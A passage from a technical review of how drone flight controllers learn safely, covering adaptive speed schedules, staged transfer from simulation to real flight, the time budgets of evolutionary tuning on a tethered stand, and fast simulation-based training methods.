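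Suppose the threshold is 0.35 metres and $\kappa$ is 20 (an invented value). At an error of 0.10 metres, the slope of $\Psi$ is 0.007, so the second term has little effect and the schedule speeds up. At 0.45 metres the slope is 0.88, about 130 times as steep, and the schedule slows down. $\alpha$ settles where the two terms balance.

The threshold is therefore a soft limit, and the balance could lie above it if the engineers gave speed too much weight. The rule also acts slowly, because the computer takes about 9 seconds to update the controller and the model, long enough for the drone to fly three fast laps. Like SafeOpt, the rule sets how ambitious the next flights will be and cannot rescue a drone that is already losing control.

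### How a better model leads to a higher speed

To predict how the error depends on $\alpha$, the computer starts from a recent real flight and works out how a slightly different schedule would have changed it. The sensitivity $S_k$ is the change in the drone's state at step $k$ for a small change in $\alpha$. It starts at zero and grows according to

$$S_{k+1} = A_k\,S_k + B_k\,\frac{du_k}{d\alpha}$$

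Here $A_k$ describes how a small change in the current state affects the next state, $B_k$ describes how a small change in the command affects the next state, and $du_k/d\alpha$ describes how the controller's command changes with $\alpha$. The calculation needs a model of the drone to supply $A_k$ and $B_k$.

Ren and colleagues start with a simple model and add a learned correction. For the drone's velocity $v$, the model is

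$$\dot{v} = c\,R e_3 - g\,e_3 + a_{\text{res}}$$

where $c$ is the thrust divided by the mass, $R e_3$ is the direction in which the thrust points, $g$ is gravity and $e_3$ points straight up. The last term, $a_{\text{res}}$, comes from a neural network that learns whatever the simple equations leave out, such as air resistance. The network also corrects the rotation rates. The computer trains it on recent flight data by comparing each predicted state with the one the drone actually reached.

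In each update, the computer spends about 3 seconds correcting the model and 6 seconds improving the controller in simulation with the corrected model. Each simulated flight starts from a state the real drone has just been in and is kept short because the model's errors build up as the flight goes on.

A better model makes the predicted error smaller, which allows a faster schedule. In a simulated wind of 5 metres per second, the first update cut the tracking error to about a quarter of its uncorrected value. Over ten updates, the top speed rose from 2.6 to 6.8 metres per second. Without the correction or the realistic starting states, the drone got no faster than 4.7 metres per second. All the versions tested with parts of the method removed still kept the error below the 0.35 metre threshold, so in these simulations a poor model limited the drone's speed but didn't make it unsafe.

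Ren and colleagues also published their code with a recording that shows the process step by step. The recording appears to come from a simulation, so its speeds do not describe the real flights.

| Update | $\alpha$ | Lap time | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 8.34 s | 0.85 m |
| 1 | 0.974 | 8.12 s | 0.16 m |
| 2 | 0.697 | 5.80 s | 0.05 m |
| 4 | 0.444 | 3.70 s | 0.07 m |
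| 8 | 0.255 | 2.12 s | 0.15 m |
| 10 | 0.250 | 2.08 s | 0.07 m |

The schedule hardly changed until the error had fallen, then sped up quickly. On the first lap, the error exceeded the threshold by half a metre. The drone has to survive its first flight at low speed with its original controller, because no learned correction exists yet. $\alpha$ eventually stopped at 0.25 because the engineers had set that as its minimum, although the error was still far below the threshold.

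### Real flights, damaged propellers and crashes

On a back-and-forth course, the real drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. On a figure of eight, it rose from 2.2 to 7.2 metres per second in about the same time. In another test, the drone flew past three landmarks while a fan blew at it. After two minutes of training, it finished in 7 seconds instead of 12.

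The tests with a heavier load and clipped propellers show why an adjustable limit is useful. Once the learned correction had reduced the error, the schedule raised the speed again, but it settled at a lower top speed than the unmodified drone had reached. A fixed speed limit would have been too high for the modified drone or too low for the unmodified one. The risk came just after the change, while the controller and the model were still fitted to the unmodified drone.

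Ren and colleagues report no crashes or failed flights, but they do not give the total number of flights, so the method's failure rate cannot be estimated from their results. They also do not describe a tether or a backup controller that would have caught the drone.

The limit on commanded rotation stayed fixed throughout at 6 radians (344 degrees) per second about each axis, and by the end the controller was often commanding the maximum. The team calculated that the fastest possible figure of eight would take 2.24 seconds with this cap and 2.02 seconds if only the motors' strength limited the drone. The real drone took 2.60 seconds, so the cap accounts for less than half of the gap between its lap and the fastest one the motors could manage. Removing the cap would mean commanding the motors individually, which the team expects to make both safety and the step from simulation to reality harder.

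The method also depends on a starting controller from a simulation with the simple model, a motion-capture system that measures the drone's position 100 times a second, and a workstation on the ground that runs the controller and does the learning. Ren and colleagues warn that fast flight can make onboard sensors noisier and slower, which the present method does not account for.

The learned correction is trained only on stable flight, so it is least accurate near the edge of the flight envelope, which is where a faster schedule takes the drone next. Ren and colleagues suggest having the drone deliberately explore uncertain states, if it can do so without losing stability. Gradual speed increases reduce the danger because each new schedule differs only somewhat from one the drone has already flown.

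### From simulation to free flight in steps

A team can also remove protections one at a time after a controller has finished learning. Sun and colleagues do this with E2E-Fly, which moves a neural network from simulation to a real drone in four steps.

The network first trains in one simulator, starting with an easy version of each harder task. For fast flight among obstacles, it first learns to reach a point in empty space, then to fly among a few obstacles, and then to fly fast without collisions. The network next flies in a second simulator with different physics. If it relies on a quirk of the first simulator, it will probably fail here, where a crash damages no hardware.

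In the third step, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real drone flies in an empty room among simulated obstacles. A motion-capture system measures the drone's position so the computer can draw the matching camera view 30 times a second. The motors, delays and motion are real, but flying into an obstacle causes no physical collision.

Sun and colleagues use a cheaper drone for risky early flights. It costs about $280 and leaves the main computer on the ground, while the $630 version carries a computer and a depth camera. Commands take about 90 milliseconds to take effect on the cheaper drone and under 30 on the other. At 5 metres per second, the cheaper drone travels 45 cm before a command takes effect, and the other less than 15. The team builds each drone's delay into the simulation, so a network that suits one drone may not suit the other.

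On both drones, a separate program takes off and hovers before it hands control to the network. It takes back control and hovers if a person orders it to or if the software detects a hazard, much like the backup controller in a Simplex system. This protects the drone only if hovering is still possible when the program takes over. Sun and colleagues do not say which limits trigger the switch.

The team trained networks for six tasks, including landing by camera and racing among obstacles, and flew them on the real drone without further training. Only the obstacle-racing network also went through hardware-in-the-loop testing. They report that the real flights closely matched the simulated ones, but give no success rates or crash counts for the real flights.

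A network that fails one of the checks has to go back to simulation, but retraining is quick. For four tasks that did not use a camera, training took about 20 minutes on average with a method that calculates exactly how each command affects the result, and about 70 minutes with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the CSIRO stand and in the Zurich flights, by contrast, the controller keeps learning after each limit loosens, so it can adapt to the conditions there.

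Hardware-in-the-loop testing also does not reproduce the airflow around obstacles, because a virtual wall or table does not deflect the wash from the propellers. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which a multirotor passing over a real obstacle gained thrust on one side and tilted away from it. The virtual images also lack some of a real camera's errors, although the team adds artificial noise during training. A network can therefore pass all the earlier steps and first encounter these effects in free flight.

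## How many flights learning takes, and how long

A real drone can only fly in real time, so learning on one costs hours as well as crashes. For an evolutionary method, the total is roughly

$$T = G \times N \times (t + r)$$

where $G$ is the number of generations and $N$ the number of candidates in each. The average candidate flies for a time $t$, including any repeat flights, and $r$ is the average time needed to reset or repair the drone afterwards.

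Safety measures change most of these numbers. The move to a longer tether came with a smaller $G$, and a monitor shortens $t$. A tether also keeps $r$ small. If one candidate in 50 broke a propeller and each repair took ten minutes, a run of 550 candidates would need almost two hours of repairs, and someone would have to be there to make them.

### The time budget of the CSIRO stand

In Howard and Elfes's 2019 experiments, each candidate flew for at most three minutes, so a generation of 20 took at most an hour of flying. Runs on the short tether averaged 45.6 generations, or at most about 46 hours of flying, and two-stage runs averaged 32.5, or at most about 33 hours. These figures exclude the time for resets, which the paper does not give.

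Most runs probably took much less, because only candidates that finish the course fly three times. Suppose 5 of the 20 finish and the other 15 fail after 5 seconds on average. The successful candidates take 15 minutes in total and the failures just over one minute. If the stand let each failing candidate fly for its full 60 seconds, the failures would also take 15 minutes, and the generation would last about 30 minutes instead of 16.

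In this example, the early-stop rule that protects the drone also nearly halves the test time. This saving shrinks as the population improves and disappears once every candidate can finish. A backup controller that keeps flying after a failure can instead lengthen testing, as it did in the STARMAC experiment, where learning stopped during each intervention.

Howard and Elfes write that the stand can produce a controller from scratch in 3 to 4 hours, a figure they attribute to the 2017 version. In that version, a successful candidate made only two 40-second flights, and a generation took at most 27 minutes. Howard's 2017 paper doesn't give a total time, but the figure is plausible. A run of 27.6 generations, the average for the search method he preferred, would take at most about 12 hours. For a run to take 3 to 4 hours, the average candidate would have to use 20 to 26 seconds, compared with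 80 for a successful one.

The same search method needed 45.6 generations on the short tether in 2019. The newer test was longer and required three successes instead of two, which may be why evolution took more generations to pass it. The longer flights and extra generations raised the upper limit from 12 hours to 46. Both versions continue until all 20 members of the population can finish the course, although an engineer would use only the best one.

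### Reducing the number of generations

In a 2017 experiment, Howard tried to reduce $G$ by changing how the search sets its own step sizes. He could also have used a smaller population or shorter flights, but he cites work by A. E. Eiben and colleagues in which the mutation rate had the largest effect on evaluation time. In differential evolution, the settings that correspond to the mutation rate are the step-size factor $F$ and the crossover rate $CR$.

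He compared four ways of setting them, with ten complete runs of each on a real hexacopter in the fan's wind. The simplest kept $F$ at 0.8 and $CR$ at 0.5 throughout. In the self-adapting version, a child inherits its parent's two rates, each multiplied by a random factor, as it did in the 2019 runs:

$$F_{\text{child}} = F_{\text{parent}} \times e^{z}$$

Here $z$ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the computer keeps the result within the permitted range. About two thirds of the time the factor is between 0.37 and 2.7, so an $F$ of 0.6 usually ends up between 0.22 and 1.6.

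The other two versions add restarts. With individual restarts, a member gets new random rates after five generations without a better child. With population restarts, all 20 members get new rates when the population's best score has not improved for five generations.

| How the search sets $F$ and $CR$ | Generations | Best controller's score | Average score of the population | Upper limit on flying time |
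|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70.5 | 124,021 | 117,483 | 31 hours |
| Self-adapting, no restarts | 32.4 (as printed) | 124,151 | 119,903 | – |
| Individual restarts | 27.6 | 127,185 | 122,563 | 12 hours |
| Population restarts | 24.4 | 124,037 | 117,455 | 11 hours |

The scores are averages over the ten runs, out of a possible 160,000.

The figure of 32.4 generations must be wrong. Howard reports that two of those ten runs took 171 and 173 generations, a total of 344, so the average would be at least 34.4 even if the other eight took none. The printed standard deviation of 59.8 fits an average in the fifties, so 32.4 may be a misprint for a number such as 52.4. Howard's finding that self-adaptation was faster than fixed rates probably still holds, because his statistical test compares the order in which runs finished, not their averages.

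If the average was in the fifties, the other eight runs averaged between 20 and 35 generations, about as many as the runs with restarts. Restarts therefore made little difference to an ordinary run, but they kept the rare run from getting stuck. A run of 172 generations could occupy the stand for up to 76 hours.

Howard's explanation is that the step sizes shrink too far in runs without restarts. $F$ averaged 0.29 in those runs and 0.76 in runs with restarts. When $F$ is small, a donor hardly differs from an existing member, so the search cannot get away from a mediocre kind of controller.

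Faster learning did not make the controllers worse. The best controllers from runs with individual restarts scored about 2.5% higher than those from the other three groups, which was statistically significant. Population restarts needed slightly fewer generations, but that difference was not significant. Their weakness is that members with poor rates must keep them until the leading controller stops improving. Howard preferred individual restarts, and the stand used them in 2019.

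The best score varied about twice as much from run to run with restarts as without them. The comparison with fixed rates also depends on how well Howard chose those rates. Howard and Elfes later described them as optimally set, but the 2017 paper says they came from a brief parameter sweep and calls them only a baseline.

### Did evolution find the best controller?

The 6,000 flights that checked the height gains could take about three times as long as the upper limit for the average two-stage run. Howard and Elfes conclude from them that evolution "successfully finds the global optimum gain settings" for their task. But the check left the other 15 gains unchanged and did not test most settings of the height gains.

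Ten settings for each of the three height gains make 1,000 combinations. The check covered 300 of them, because it always held one gain at its evolved value. Two of its three maps show several separate peaks, so a better combination could lie outside the maps. Testing ten settings for each of the 18 gains would mean 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take almost two trillion years at one minute each.

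It is also unclear how much of the range the check covered. For example, its proportional gains run from −0.1 to −1, while the first generation draws height gains between 0 and 30. Howard and Elfes do not explain the change of sign and scale.

Their own test flights give a further reason for doubt. On the course they used for the check, one controller from the short tether scored 2% higher than the best two-stage controller. Either a better controller already existed, or the tests cannot measure differences as small as 2% and so cannot identify the best controller. The average two-stage controller also scored about 8% less than the best one, so evolution did not reach the same quality every time.

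### Training in simulation first

A simulator can run much faster than real time, and crashes in it damage nothing. In *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023) took 18 seconds on a laptop to train a neural network to control a quadrotor. The network sets the four motor speeds directly, without a conventional controller underneath. The earlier projects they list took between 27 minutes and 30 hours, and some of those learned easier kinds of control.

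The training used 300,000 simulated control steps, or about 50 minutes of flight at 100 steps a second. That is less than the 3 to 4 hours the CSIRO stand needs, so this method would be practical on a real drone if the drone could survive the crashes.

The team trained ten networks from different random starting points and flew each on a real 27-gram Crazyflie. All ten hovered without crashing and flew a figure of eight. The team then removed parts of the training method one at a time and repeated the flights.

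| What the team left out of training | Hover flights without a crash | Figure of eight without a crash | Figure of eight after ten times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gradually stricter rewards | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The network's record of its recent commands | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The delay of the simulated motors | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

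The motors of a Crazyflie take about 0.15 seconds to complete 63% of a change in speed. A network trained with instant motors does not learn to allow for this delay, and extra training in the same simulator did not help. Stricter rewards mainly saved time. These tests involved dozens of crashes, which is acceptable with a 27-gram drone but not with a heavy one.

Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) cut training time further with *Crazyflow*, a simulator that runs up to 900 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card. They used it to train a path-following network in 1.56 seconds. They also threw a real drone into the air and trained a recovery network from scratch in 0.37 seconds, soon enough to recover the drone before it hit the ground. An object that falls from rest drops 67 cm in that time. Real and simulated flights of a standard Crazyflie under a conventional controller differed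 by 1 to 6 cm.

Training still takes hours for tasks with cameras or unusual aircraft. In *HyperDrone* (2026), training a network to turn a drone towards a target by camera takes about 4 hours on a high-end graphics card and 15 on a cheaper one. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) reports a training time of about 16 hours for a drone with tilting rotors.

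These training times leave out the work of making the simulator match the drone. *Data-Driven System Identification of Quadrotors Subject to Motor Delays* (2024) reduces this work to about a minute of flight, with three simple manoeuvres and no extra equipment. A network trained on the resulting model flew a real drone in gusts of up to 8 metres per second. But the drone needs a working controller to make those manoeuvres, as it does for SafeOpt, so a team with a new airframe that nobody can yet fly would first have to develop one.

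Training for many drones at once also avoids the measurement. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) generated 1,000 different simulated quadrotors, trained a separate network for each, and then trained one small network, with 2,084 parameters, to imitate all 1,000. The small network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without retraining, and adjusted to each within milliseconds. A quadrotor of a familiar kind may therefore need no tuning flights. The tests did not include hexacopters.

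### Learning on the drone with little or no simulation

Learning entirely on a drone without a tether used to wear out the hardware. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a Crazyflie first flew with random commands for a few seconds. A neural network learned from this data how the drone responds to commands. The computer used the network to choose commands for the next ten flights, retrained it on the new data, and repeated the cycle. Early flights often ended in crashes, which supplied useful data about steep tilts.

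The final networks learned from about 104 seconds of data in one version (2,608 measurements at 25 a second) and about 193 seconds in another (9,655 at 50 a second). The longest flights lasted just over 5 seconds. According to the paper, the limited lifetime of the hardware is one reason why performance peaked before the end.

*Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (Blaha, Smeur and Remes, 2024) describes a method that needed 450 milliseconds of flight data and no simulator. The method starts with equations for how a quadrotor moves, but without the numbers that describe the particular drone, such as how strongly each motor turns it. In flight, the software briefly runs each motor at different power levels and records the motor speeds, accelerations and rotation. From these measurements it estimates 52 numbers, which it uses to calculate the controller's gains.

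The main danger is that the drone spins too fast for its rotation sensor, which can measure up to 2,000 degrees per second. Beyond that, the software can no longer estimate which way is up. The software therefore divides the remaining margin equally among the motors it has yet to test. If a drone with four motors starts without rotation, the first motor may add up to 500 degrees per second. If it adds all 500, the second may add a third of the remaining 1,500, or another 500. The software ends a test early if the motor reaches its share.

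The team launched one real quadrotor 57 times, to heights of 3.5 to 4 metres, using a known controller to make the launches repeatable. The new controller steadied the drone every time, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. The method also succeeded with 1,000 randomly generated quadrotors in simulation. It requires motors with speed feedback, and position control after recovery used an external tracking system.

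The CSIRO stand takes hours to tune 18 gains, while Blaha and colleagues' method finds 52 numbers in half a second, largely because the two use measurements differently. The stand reduces a whole flight to one score, which does not show which gain was at fault. Blaha and colleagues' software takes 2,000 measurements a second, or 900 during the test, and compares each one with known equations for how a quadrotor works. However, the stand can handle effects missing from those equations, and it scores a controller on how well it flies a course in wind. The single-throw experiments tested only recovery and basic position control, and the drone oscillated slightly afterwards.

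Some recent methods combine brief training in simulation with learning in flight. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, trained a network in simulation for about 15 seconds, without random variation in the drone's properties. During real flight, the computer updated the network every 5 seconds, using a model it kept correcting with new flight data. Two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds of flight, were enough to compensate for 70 grams added to a 190-gram quadrotor flying in a fan's wind.

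In simulation, they compared this adapting network with one that was trained for about two hours and then fixed. The fixed network had trained with disturbances of up to 1 metre per second squared in each direction. Within that range, it hovered about as accurately as the adapting network and flew a circle more accurately. At 2 metres per second squared, the fixed network crashed on both test courses, while the adapting one kept flying.

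| Source | What the method starts with | Real flight used for learning | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, 2017 version of the stand | Random gains | 3 to 4 hours | A controller that finishes the course in wind |
| *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Random commands | About 2 to 3 minutes | Longest flight just over 5 seconds |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A working controller | 2.5 minutes | Better gains, no unsafe flight |
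| Blaha and colleagues | Equations without the drone's numbers | 0.45 seconds | Steadied in 57 of 57 launches |
| Eschmann and colleagues, 2023 | 18 seconds of simulation | None | 10 of 10 hovered |
| Pan, Xing and colleagues | 15 seconds of simulation | 10 to 15 seconds | Adapted to a new load and wind |
| Ren and colleagues | Seconds of simulation | 100 seconds | Top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second |

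The results are too different to rank the methods by flight time. Ren and colleagues improved a drone that could already fly, while the CSIRO stand started with gains that mostly could not lift the drone off the floor. Pan, Xing and colleagues do not report how many crashes they had in real flights, and neither do Ren and colleagues. For an untethered drone, the number of crashes matters as much as the flight time, because a half-hour repair after one crash takes 18 times as long as the 100 seconds of flight in which Ren and colleagues' drone learned.
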